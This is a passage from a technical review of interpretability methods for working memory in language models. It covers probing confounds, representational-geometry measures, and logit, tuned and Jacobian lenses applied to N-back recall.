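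*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how a researcher could check for such a cue. Its probes predict whether an internal vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well by detecting position alone. One control task shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, which preserves any effect of position but removes any other link between vectors and labels. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same shuffle would be easy to run on N-back. Position probably doesn't explain the AUCs near 1, since it would have to predict the label almost perfectly, but it could contribute to GPT-2's 0.84.

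Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes were already well above chance in the earliest layers, because questions at different levels use different words. Accuracy reached 90% by layer 2 in one model, layer 4 in two others and layer 11 in the fourth, and then stayed high. Since wording alone put the early probes well above chance, it is hard to tell how much of the later accuracy reflects anything deeper. Gong's curves don't have this problem because they start at chance at the input.

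### Information that is present but unused

Gong says that the model "knows where the match was", meaning that the vectors at the query record the matching letter's position. Even if they do, that information can affect the answer only if a later component reads it, and a probe doesn't test whether one does.

Researchers raised this objection to probing well before anyone applied probing to N-back. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that networks can encode properties that their task does not require. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it from the model's vectors and measuring the effect on word prediction. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected prediction. A high AUC therefore does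 not show how much a model relies on the information. The models may still use it, since their preference in Gong's experiment separates matches from lures slightly.

In the white bear study, Ramnauth and Scassellati argue that the forbidden concept stays in the vectors and also influences the text. They measured how close each output was in meaning to the concept. The average was 0.395 when the prompt asked for the concept, 0.284 when it said to avoid the concept, and 0.275 when it didn't mention it. However, an instruction to avoid something unrelated, such as flowers, gave 0.299. If the forbidden concept were influencing the text, we would expect the instruction that names it to give a higher average than the unrelated one.

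That comparison is also confounded, because the outputs with the unrelated instruction named the concept 12.3% of the time, which raises their average. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded any output that broke the instruction to avoid the concept. All the differences are small compared with the effect of asking for the concept. Their probes give good evidence that the concept remains readable, but the case that it affects the output is weak, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

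Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation *deployable* in some context if it plays a causal role in the response, and *inert* if it does not. They gave four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, long strings of unrelated words. A random walk on a hidden grid determined the order, so consecutive words were neighbours on the grid. (Other strings used pairs of neighbours from a hidden line.) After enough text, the models' vectors for the words mirrored the layout. Lepori and colleagues established this from distances between the vectors rather than with probes.

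The models could use this layout in some circumstances. They reliably continued the string with a valid neighbour when it began their own reply, so that the next word had to follow at once. They often failed when the string was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the reply. The word vectors mirrored the layout about equally well in both cases, so worse encoding can't explain the difference.

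In a harder test, the models had to infer a rule, such as "two steps down the grid", from up to ten examples and apply it to a new word. The best scores were around 40%, on the smallest grids, where picking a random neighbour would score 33% on one-step rules. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the hidden layout was a line, but they also scored very poorly on grids.

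This failure may differ from Gong's, although in both cases the vectors contain the information and the output is wrong. Lepori and colleagues also examined the vectors for the same words inside the examples of the rule and found a weaker grid pattern there. The layout was present at the positions of the original string but had not fully reached the positions where it was needed. In N-back, Gong's probe is applied to the position that produces the answer, so the problem there can't be in moving information between positions. It must be in the remaining layers or at the readout.

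A small invented example shows how a readout can fail even when the vector contains the answer. Let *s* be +1 for a match and −1 for a lure, and let *d* be unwanted content from other letters, which varies at random around zero with a standard deviation of 4. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the first containing *s* + *d* and the second containing *d* alone. A model whose fixed weights read only the first dimension has an AUC of about 0.64, because *d* varies much more than *s*. A trained probe can learn to subtract the second dimension from the first, which leaves *s* and gives an AUC of 1.00.

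Gong's medians of 0.63 and 1.00 in 2-back fit the interference account, in which something like this happens on a larger scale, but they also fit a model in which no unwanted content disturbs the decision. Such a model might track relative position because word order matters in all text, but answer N-back by a looser rule that accepts any recent repeat. A probe would still find the position information, even though the model's answers would not depend on it.

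## Measuring how item representations separate and converge across layers

Once a probe reaches an AUC of 1.00, it can't show whether two groups of vectors are moving closer together or farther apart. Nor can it show whether the target and the distractors share the same directions, which matters for interference. Researchers use geometric measures to answer these questions. One pattern they look for is *separation and re-convergence*, in which item representations move apart over some layers and become similar again over later ones. Some common measures can produce or hide this pattern without any change in the items themselves.

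### Cosine similarity and distance

The most common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Suppose the vectors for two letters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. A layer then adds (3, 3) to both, perhaps because both letters appear in the same format. The vectors are now (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their dot product is 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The difference between the vectors is still (1, −1), although on a plot of raw cosines the letters would seem to have become almost identical.

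The usual remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the average over all items at that layer before computing cosines. This removes the shared vector, but the resulting cosines can be misleading. With only two items, the centred vectors always point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 whatever the model does. For *k* items that are all equally far apart, it is −1/(*k* − 1), or about −0.05 for twenty letters. Centred cosines also stay the same if all twenty letters shrink toward their average by the same factor, so they can't be used to detect that kind of convergence.

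A researcher who wants to detect that kind of convergence needs a distance, and needs to compare it with how much the vectors vary for other reasons. For the letters "r" and "s", one such measure is

separation = ‖μ(r) − μ(s)‖ / σ

where μ(r) is the average vector over many occurrences of "r", and σ is the typical spread of the vectors for a single letter around their average. It resembles d′, with a distance in many dimensions in place of a distance along one scale. The next table applies several measures to the two invented letters, with a starting spread of 0.5.

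| What the layers do | Vectors | Raw cosine | Distance | Distance after scaling each vector to length 1 | Distance ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Add (3, 3) to both | (4, 3) and (3, 4) | 0.96 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 2.83 |
| Add (3, 3), then double everything | (8, 6) and (6, 8) | 0.96 | 2.83 | 0.28 | 2.83 |
| Blend the two letters | (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

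The difference between the letters shrinks relative to the noise only in the last row, and only the measure in the last column distinguishes that row from the others. Raw cosine makes the letters appear to converge more in the two rows where they are as easy to tell apart as before.

These distortions are likely in real models. Residual vectors tend to get longer with depth because each layer adds to them, so plain distances between items tend to grow too. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando, 2025) reports that residual-stream activations grow dense over the layers and are highly correlated between successive layers. Each layer therefore carries over much of what it receives. Any large component that all items share will dominate the raw cosine similarity between them.

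Measured separation can depend on whether the vectors are taken before or after the model rescales them. Suppose the part of the vector that identifies the letter has length 2 at both an early and a later layer, while the whole stream grows from length 10 to length 50. A head or MLP reads the stream only after rescaling, so the letter's share of its input drops from 20% to 4%. A measure on the raw vectors would correctly show no change, while one on the rescaled vectors would correctly show a large one. The rescaled measure is closer to what the next component receives, but a smaller share does no harm if the noise has shrunk equally and the component's weights are large enough to compensate.

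Noise also inflates the separation measure, because averages of noisy vectors are never exactly equal. If two letters have identical distributions in a 512-dimensional stream, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, averages of 20 vectors per letter will be about 7 apart by chance. This false distance will vary between layers if the noise does. Researchers can correct for it by computing the difference between the averages separately on each half of the data, then taking the dot product of the two results. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so their contribution to the dot product is zero on average.

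### Subspaces and cross-layer decoding

Twenty letters form 190 pairs, so it is often easier to treat the letters as a group. Subtracting the overall average from each letter's average leaves twenty vectors that span at most 19 dimensions, the *item-identity subspace*. Gong estimates this subspace in each of his models.

*Principal angles* measure how much two such subspaces overlap. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspaces. A floor and a wall share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. If the columns of *A* are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of *B* are the same for the other, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of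 *A*ᵀ*B*.

Angles between unrelated subspaces fall below 90 degrees. For two random 19-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional residual stream, the smallest angle is around 70 degrees. Noise increases the measured angles, because two estimates of the same subspace from different data never match perfectly. A researcher can estimate this effect by splitting the data in half and measuring the angle between the subspaces estimated from each half.

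For recall, this method would be most useful for comparing letters at different distances. An analysis could group the vectors at the query's position by which letter was two places back, compute a subspace from the group averages, and then do the same for the letter three places back. If the two subspaces are at right angles, a later component can read one letter without interference from the other. If they coincide, the vector contains a blend, such as 0.6 of the "r" direction and 0.4 of the "s" direction. Only the amounts then show which letter was at which distance, and a disturbance of 0.2 could reverse their order.

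*Cross-layer decoding* tests whether an item's code stays the same with depth. A researcher trains a probe on one layer and tests it on all the others. If a probe trained on layer 10 works at layer 10 but fails at layer 20, while a probe trained on layer 20 works there, both layers contain the information but encode it in different directions. Standardising each layer separately first is best, because otherwise a change in average or scale can make the probe fail. Success at a nearby layer means little, since the residual stream carries old content forward.

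A similarity curve can dip without any loss of information. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares two ways of estimating the direction that separates reasoning prompts from factual-recall prompts. The cosine between the two estimates was about 0.99 at layer 1, fell to about 0.73 near layer 15, and recovered to between 0.85 and 0.89 in late layers. The AUC for each estimate was about 0.99 at the start and at or near 1.0 from the middle layers on. The paper warns against inferring what a layer computes from curves like this.

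### Entangled items in working-memory tasks

Xiong and colleagues found that their models encode several items in entangled representations rather than simply copying the relevant item from the context. Successfully recalling the target depends on actively suppressing the irrelevant content. Models that differed a lot in working-memory performance still converged on this mechanism.

"Entangled" could mean that one vector contains several letters, or that those letters also share directions. Only shared directions make it hard to select the target. Measuring the angles between the subspaces for different distances would be the most direct way to tell the two cases apart. A shortage of space is more likely to cause overlap in recurrent networks than in transformers, because a recurrent network has to carry the past in a state of fixed size. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs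 under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies how memory demands affect the geometry of recurrent networks.

Relative-position information was found to rise in middle layers and fade toward the output, a pattern that resembles separation followed by re-convergence. The fading is good evidence that how far back an item appeared becomes harder to decode, but weaker evidence that the representations of the items themselves converge. The vectors for "r" and "s" could stay equally far apart in every layer while information about how far back each letter appeared rose and faded.

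### Separation in other tasks

Research on *in-context learning*, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, provides clearer evidence of separation. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave seven Llama and Gemma models classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each prompt normally had eight solved examples followed by a new case. At every layer, they trained a logistic classifier on the last token's vector and tested it on held-out cases. They call the classifier's accuracy the *separability score*. For two-way tasks, they prove that a model's accuracy can't exceed the best separability along any single direction in its final vectors.

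Separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, after which the vectors aligned with the output weights. Attention heads that copy from the previous token contributed a lot to the rise. Switching off the top tenth of these heads substantially reduced separability and cut accuracy from 81% to 33%, while switching off the same number of random heads left accuracy at 79%. Separability was nearly as high with no solved examples in the prompt, although adding examples raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points. The models separate the cases largely as a result of processing them, whether or not they can do the task.

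Yang and colleagues also tracked the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the vectors vary appreciably. With examples in the prompt, it rose and then fell, so the vectors spread out and later concentrated along fewer directions. The separability score stayed level during the fall, so the model kept the differences between labels, which classification requires, and lost some of the others. A fall in effective dimension therefore does not by itself show that the labels re-converged.

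*Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from largely the same group as the working-memory study, reports a similar link between separation and success. The models classified examples whose labels came from structure in the models' own internal representations. When learning succeeded, the geometry changed in a way that made the classes easier to separate. Performance also depended on the representations' initial structure. The models performed worse than their representations allowed, much as Gong's models do in N-back.

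These papers measure separation between classes, and a recall task needs separation between individual items. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, come closer to this. They repeated a pair of tokens *x* and *y* many times in the context of six models, each with 1 to 9 billion parameters, until the model reliably predicted *y* after *x*. They then computed

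Δ*S* = cos(*x*, *y* at repetition *r*) − cos(*x*, *y* at first occurrence)

from the last layer's vectors. A positive value means that the tokens have become more alike. Once accuracy had levelled off, pairs with a low initial cosine had become more alike, pairs between 0.55 and 0.75 had become less alike, and pairs above that had barely changed. This U-shaped curve matches a theory of human memory, in which moderately similar memories compete and so move apart.

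The right-hand side of the U may have a simpler cause. Kolling and colleagues list sample pairs for each model, and 28 of the 36 with an initial cosine above 0.85 pair a token with itself, such as "hotel" and "hotel". Repeating such a pair produces a long run of one token, so there is almost no reason for the vectors at odd and even positions to differ. In a larger set of pairs, the most similar ones did move apart when *y* also resembled many other possible continuations. The finding that competition from other continuations makes pairs less alike therefore seems better supported than the U shape.

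The measure's meaning also depends on the layer. By the last layer, the vector at *x* mostly serves to predict the next token, *y*, and the vector at *y* mostly serves to predict *x*. A change in their cosine might therefore reflect a change in the predictions more than in how the model represents the two tokens. The formula also uses raw cosines, so a shared component that grew over the repetitions would make every pair look more alike.

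The geometric pattern can differ between tasks. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) examined the path that Gemma 2's vectors trace from one token to the next. The paths became consistently straighter in natural text and in tasks with a hidden grid, but not in question answering or tasks with a few solved examples. N-back prompts resemble the latter group, so results from natural text may not apply to them.

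### What re-convergence could mean

If items do become more similar in late layers, at least three explanations are possible. The model may have lost the identity of the items. It may have converted them into an answer, so keeping them separate is no longer necessary. Or the similarity may be an artefact of a growing shared vector. Distinguishing these explanations takes a combination of measures rather than a single curve.

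| Explanation | Raw cosine between items | Distance ÷ spread | Probe for the item | Probe for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Loss of item identity | Usually rises | Falls | Falls | Does not improve |
| Conversion to an answer code | Rises for items with the same answer | Falls for items with the same answer | Falls | Stays high or improves |

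*An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* identifies attention heads and MLPs that clear information from the residual stream after early layers have used it, which is one way a model can lose information in late layers. Clearing a distractor's letter would be the suppression that Xiong and colleagues say recall requires, but clearing the target's letter before the model has made its comparison would cause an error. Re-convergence could therefore accompany either success or failure, and a researcher would have to compare successful and failed trials.

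*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence of conversion. The study used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same ABBA pattern but share no words. In middle layers, a probe trained on one vocabulary became better at recognising the pattern in the other, while a probe for the visible word became worse. N-back requires much the same step from particular letters to the relation "same" or "different". However, these probes read only what each layer adds to the residual stream, so the words may have remained readable in the stream.

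A model can convert items into a conclusion without losing their identity. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the geometry of individual stimuli stayed stable from lower to higher layers while the representation of a hidden context grew stronger. The context was also somewhat easier to decode in sessions where the model made the required inference than in those where it didn't (0.794 against 0.755). The residual stream can hold both the item and the conclusion, so a model can answer without item representations converging again.

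Gong's probe results allow part of this test. His probe separates matches from lures, which on those trials is the same as separating the two correct answers. If the model converted the items into a code for the correct answer, this distinction would stay readable or become clearer, but it fades toward the output. A growing shared vector can't explain the fading either, because a probe fitted separately at each layer adjusts to it. The remaining explanation is that some of the distinction is lost, which could happen if the model converts both matches and lures into the answer "match".

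### Memories and distractors in the brain

The idea that a memory can avoid interference by occupying different directions from a distractor comes from neuroscience. Researchers scan people who are remembering the tilt of one striped pattern for several seconds while looking at another with a different tilt. They use the average activity for each tilt to compute one plane for remembered tilts and another for distractor tilts, then measure the angle between the planes. In early visual cortex, the angle is larger than noise alone would produce, and a decoder trained on the remembered tilt reads the distractor's tilt less well. The protection is only partial, since a distractor still makes the remembered tilt harder to decode.

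Brains may also protect memories from sensory interference in other ways. *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits* (Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday et al., 2025) compared recurrent networks with recordings from macaques. The networks could protect a memory by blocking sensory input, by strengthening connections to keep the memory stable, or by reversing cells' preferences, so that a cell responded to one stimulus when it was seen and to the opposite stimulus when that one was remembered. A combination of blocking and reversal best fit the recordings from one visual area.

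Principal angles can mislead when cells reverse their preferences. If every cell reversed exactly, the remembered and visible stimuli would have opposite vectors but occupy the same subspace, so the principal angles would be zero and the two codes would seem to overlap completely. If cells carrying half of the signal reversed, the two codes could instead be at right angles. The cosines between matching items are therefore worth reporting alongside the angles between subspaces.

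The comparison with transformers is also imperfect. In these experiments, the distractor is something the subject is looking at and the target is a memory. In N-back, the target and distractors are all earlier letters, so the task is closer to holding several memories and attending to one of them. Researchers have found orthogonal codes for attended and unattended memories in people and in trained recurrent networks, so it is reasonable to look for them in transformers.

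### Geometry as a by-product of copying

A general objection to reading much into any of this geometry is that simple copying could produce it as a side effect. The debate concerns the random-walk task that Lepori and colleagues also used, in which the representations of words come to mirror a hidden grid. Two kinds of attention head may explain most of the behaviour. *Previous-token heads* copy content from the token just before. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "bird" once followed "apple", it must be a neighbour of "apple", so a model can give valid answers without any map of the grid.

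The map could still appear through simple averaging. Suppose each word starts with its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and previous-token heads add the average of its four neighbours' vectors, as they would over a long walk. The cosine between adjacent words then rises from 0 to 0.4. It is 0.1 for diagonal neighbours, 0.05 for words two steps apart in a straight line, and 0 for words farther away. The vectors now reflect distances on the grid, although nothing has represented the grid itself. Results from switching off heads in Llama 3.1 8B fit this account. The grid pattern breaks down when the main previous-token heads are removed, but it survives the removal of the main induction heads, which makes predictions much worse.

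Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replies that the geometry contributes to the model's answer. He found the three dimensions that best captured the grid pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and removed them from the residual stream. The probability the model gave to valid neighbours dropped from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 copying heads lowered the probability to 28%, and removing the three dimensions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads help with the task.

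The experiment shows that the model uses some information in those three dimensions, but that information may not be the layout. Ransome computed the dimensions from the differences between the words' average vectors, so they also help to identify the words, and a copying circuit depends on word identity. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost none of this information, so removing them is a weak control. A stricter control would remove three other dimensions that distinguish the words equally well but don't follow the grid.

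The same objection applies to entangled items in N-back. Many heads copy recent content forward in all kinds of text because recent words help predict the next one. The vector at a query could therefore mix recent letters even if the model were not storing any of them for the task. In Gong's prompts, an answer and a line break separate the letters, so a strict previous-token head would not copy the preceding letter, but heads that attend slightly farther back could. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same letters without the N-back instruction and worked answers. If the overlap were just as large, it would come from general copying of recent text rather than a recall strategy, though it could still interfere with recall.

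## Comparing layer contents with the readout weights

Copying may leave several recent letters in the final vector at the query, but they can change the answer only to the extent that their representations point along the readout vectors of the possible answers.

Suppose the answer is one of two items, and the final vector contains 2 units of target content *t* and 1.5 units of distractor content *d*:

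*h* = 2*t* + 1.5*d*

Each item scores 1 on its own readout vector and 0.2 on the other item's, because the two vectors overlap slightly. The target's score is 2 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3, and the distractor's is 2 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 1 = 1.9. The next table shows how the target's lead grows as distractor content decreases.

| Units of distractor | Target's score | Distractor's score | Target's lead | Probability of the target if only these two compete |
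|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 2.15 | 1.15 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 83% |

Halving the distractor raises the lead from 0.4 to 1.0, although it slightly lowers the target's score. A researcher who tracked only the target's score would wrongly conclude that removing distractor content made recall worse.

Suppose the vector also contains a lot of content at right angles to both readout vectors, such as a record of which item came first. A probe would find this content easily, and it might account for most of the variance, but it can't change which item scores higher. It can only reduce the lead, because the model rescales the final vector before computing scores. If the extra content doubled the vector's overall size, both scores would halve and the lead would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

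This reasoning is exact only for the final vector. At an earlier layer, content at right angles to the readout weights can still affect the answer if a later component reads it and writes something that points along them. Methods for comparing a layer with the readout weights differ mainly in how they treat the layers between that layer and the readout.

### Applying the output weights early

Several of these methods are known as lenses. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into output that people can more or less interpret, usually a distribution over tokens. The simplest is the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding matrix *U* directly to an earlier layer:

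scores = *U*ᵀ norm(*h*(*l*))

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling. The logit lens in effect assumes that the remaining layers change nothing. This is reasonable near the output, because the residual stream carries earlier content forward, but it fails at earlier layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

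The *tuned lens* tries to correct for the remaining layers by fitting a matrix *A* and an offset *b* at each layer:

scores = *U*ᵀ norm(*A*(*l*)*h*(*l*) + *b*(*l*))

Training adjusts *A* and *b* until the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the output very well, but often by skipping the content a researcher wants to see. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the model, *A* did almost nothing, and the improvement over the logit lens came from *b*, which is the same for every input. It would be a poor way to follow a distractor, since it could show the likely answer while the distractor was still stronger in the vector.

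*Direct logit attribution* divides the final scores among the model's components. If *o* is the vector that a head or MLP adds at the position where the model answers, then

direct contribution to the target's lead = (*u*(target) − *u*(distractor)) · *o* / *s*

where *u* is an item's readout vector and *s* is the final rescaling factor, which the researcher holds at its actual value. These contributions and that of the original token vector add up to the total lead.

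Direct logit attribution leaves out a component's effects through later layers. For example, a head in layer 5 might write "the matching letter was three back" in a direction orthogonal to the readout weights, and an MLP in layer 20 might use this to lower the score of "m". The method would attribute the entire decrease to the MLP and none to the head, even though the model would have accepted the lure without the head.

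### Content that later components erase

Direct logit attribution can also greatly overstate a component's effect. In *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, Janiak and colleagues identified heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. Suppose an early head adds 2 units toward the answer "Boston", a middle layer uses them, and a later head then adds −1.9 units, leaving only 0.1 at the readout. The attribution lists +2 for the first head and −1.9 for the second, so both could easily top a ranking of the most important components, although together they barely affect the score.

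This is a particular risk in recall, because suppressing a distractor should also produce a positive contribution followed by a negative one. To distinguish routine clearing from distractor suppression, a researcher could compare trials where Boston is the target with trials where it is a distractor. Routine clearing should remove about the same share of the content in both cases, whereas distractor suppression should remove more when Boston is the distractor. A researcher could also delete the first head's output and see whether the second head's contribution shrinks. If it doesn't, the second head wasn't responding to the first.

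Running totals avoid part of the problem. A logit lens applied after both heads have written their output includes their net contribution of 0.1 units, regardless of what each head wrote on its own. But a total can't show which component is responsible for it.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, a group at Anthropic, introduced a lens that estimates what the remaining layers do to a vector from cause and effect. They make a small change to the residual vector at layer *l* and position *t*, and work out how much each dimension of the final vectors changes as a result. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

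*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

The average covers all positions *t*, and for each one, all positions *t*′ from *t* onward. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, then applies the output weights as usual:

scores = *U*ᵀ norm(*J*(*l*)*h*(*l*))

If *J* is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. To see how they can differ, suppose that later layers typically turn one unit along dimension 1 into half a unit along dimension 2, and the readout vector for "r" is one unit along dimension 2. The logit lens then gives a unit vector along dimension 1 a score of 0 for "r", while the J-lens gives it 0.5.

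Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the way one prompt happens to use the content. It also means the lens is not optimized to predict the output, unlike the tuned lens. On the Mars question, the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". It was better than the other two lenses at finding known intermediate steps on all six sets of prompts, although its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two.

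In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise for roughly the first third of the layers. They are meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and after that they show the next token the model will produce. Within that range, about 25 of the lens's token directions are active at a typical position, and combinations of them never account for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such combinations the *J-space*.

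That small share has most of the influence on which item the model names. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Gurnee and colleagues split each item's vector into a J-space part, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then replaced the chosen item with another, using only one part at a time and scaling both to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

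This fits the worked example's point that most of the content identifying an item can have little effect on whether the model names it. It is partly true by construction, because the lens is built from directions that affect output tokens. The same directions also matter for intermediate steps that the model never names, which is more surprising. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

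### Holding a concept in mind or dismissing it

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an instruction can control what the lens picks up. They had models copy a sentence about a crooked painting while thinking about something unrelated, such as citrus fruits. "Orange" was the top readout across a range of layers midway through the word "crookedly", even though the models output only the copied sentence. When the models were told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared at later layers.

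They compared four kinds of instruction. The concept almost never appeared in the readouts when the prompt didn't mention it. Mentioning it was nearly as effective as asking the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it at about the same level as a mention, but telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task left it at a much lower level. A model can therefore partly keep irrelevant content out of these directions, depending on how the prompt describes it. As in the white bear study, prohibiting a concept failed to remove it, but here the evidence comes from positions where the text is about something else.

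Holding irrelevant content has a small negative effect. The answer reached the top five readouts somewhere in the copied sentence on 95% of trials when the model did only the arithmetic, but on 72% when it also had to concentrate on a concept. The concept and the answer rarely appeared at the same token.

An experiment with word lists is closer to recall, though the model only had to read them. At each comma in a list of 80 unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 readouts at some layer of the middle band, but only one or two were at any single layer. The number didn't grow as the list got longer, because older words dropped out. If N-back works the same way, distractors don't keep accumulating at the query, and the recent ones are the most likely to interfere. But a word below the top 25 could still have some influence, and asking the model to recall the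 list might bring older words back.

Lists from a single category gave a very different result. After the first few animals, nearly all 80 were among the top readouts, including those the model had not read yet. When the list moved on to a new category, the old one disappeared from the top readouts within a few words. The category alone can therefore give an item a high score, so a high score is weak evidence that the model has retrieved that item. This is a serious problem for tasks where the items are all letters or all cities.

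Unwanted content can also be useful in middle layers. In another test, a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the direction for "France" between 38% and 54% of the depth made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, but had almost no effect on its ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. Removing the same direction between 75% and 92% made "France" less likely in both cases. The model seems to need the concept in the middle layers to avoid giving it as the answer later, so a distractor's score there could reflect either interference or part of the process that prevents interference.

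A readout also doesn't show that the current answer depends on the content. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Before the swap, "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts about equally often in each task, so only the intervention revealed which answers depended on it.

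### Replication and criticism

Most of these results come from Anthropic's large models, while Gong's N-back models have at most 14 billion parameters. In *J-space, open models*, Elie applied the method to smaller open models and found three similar blocks of layers in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Elie says that an AI model ran the experiments almost autonomously and that he is not an expert in the field, so his results are best treated as preliminary.

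Elie's main addition is to separate effects by distance. The original lens averages a change's effect on the current token with its effect on all later ones. He found that at most a quarter of the immediate effect reaches the next token, and only 3–6% does at the deepest layers. In the two models he tested on 4,096-token sequences, changes to early layers had longer-lasting effects than changes to the middle band, the opposite of what we would expect if the middle band were where a model holds information for later. These results suggest using only the effect on the current token for N-back, where the answer comes from the query's own position. Gurnee and colleagues tried a similar version on Sonnet 4.5 and report that it made little difference to their overall results.

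Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, including Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues objected that 25 active concepts seems too many for a system with limited capacity. They suggested that reading the contents out as tokens inflates the count, since several tokens can describe one object or scene. The list experiment showed one or two unrelated words per layer, which supports their suggestion.

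They also argued that the paper had not fully shown that content enters the J-space in an all-or-none way. Gurnee and colleagues later added an experiment that gives some evidence that it does. They blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's vector changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. If blends of a target and a distractor behaved the same way, a distractor slightly weaker than the target would do little harm, but a slightly stronger one would replace the target completely. However, the experiment blended the countries in the input, whereas a distractor in N-back reaches the query through attention, possibly after the switch has happened.

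*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method has found something significant in models but warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact. The warning applies to the edges of the middle band, which Gurnee and colleagues chose from the lens's own statistics. They acknowledge that the noise in early layers could be a failure of the lens and that the transitions are more gradual in some models.

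The lens also produces a list of words with no structure, which is a greater limitation for recall than for most uses. Readouts of "r", "s" and "d" at a query would not show which letter was two places back, as N-back requires.

### Alignment as a late stage

Two classes can be easy to separate at a layer even when the difference between them is badly aligned with the readout. Suppose the vectors for the two classes are 2 units apart, along a direction 80 degrees from *w*, the difference between the two answers' readout vectors. The gap along *w* is 2 × cos(80°), or 0.35. If a later layer rotates the vectors so that the angle is 20 degrees, the gap grows to 1.88, although a probe could separate the classes equally well before and after.

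Yang and colleagues found something similar in their in-context classification tasks, where the direction between the classes lined up with the output weights only after separability had levelled off. Induction heads contributed to this alignment. Solved examples raised accuracy far more than separability, so they probably helped mainly by improving alignment.

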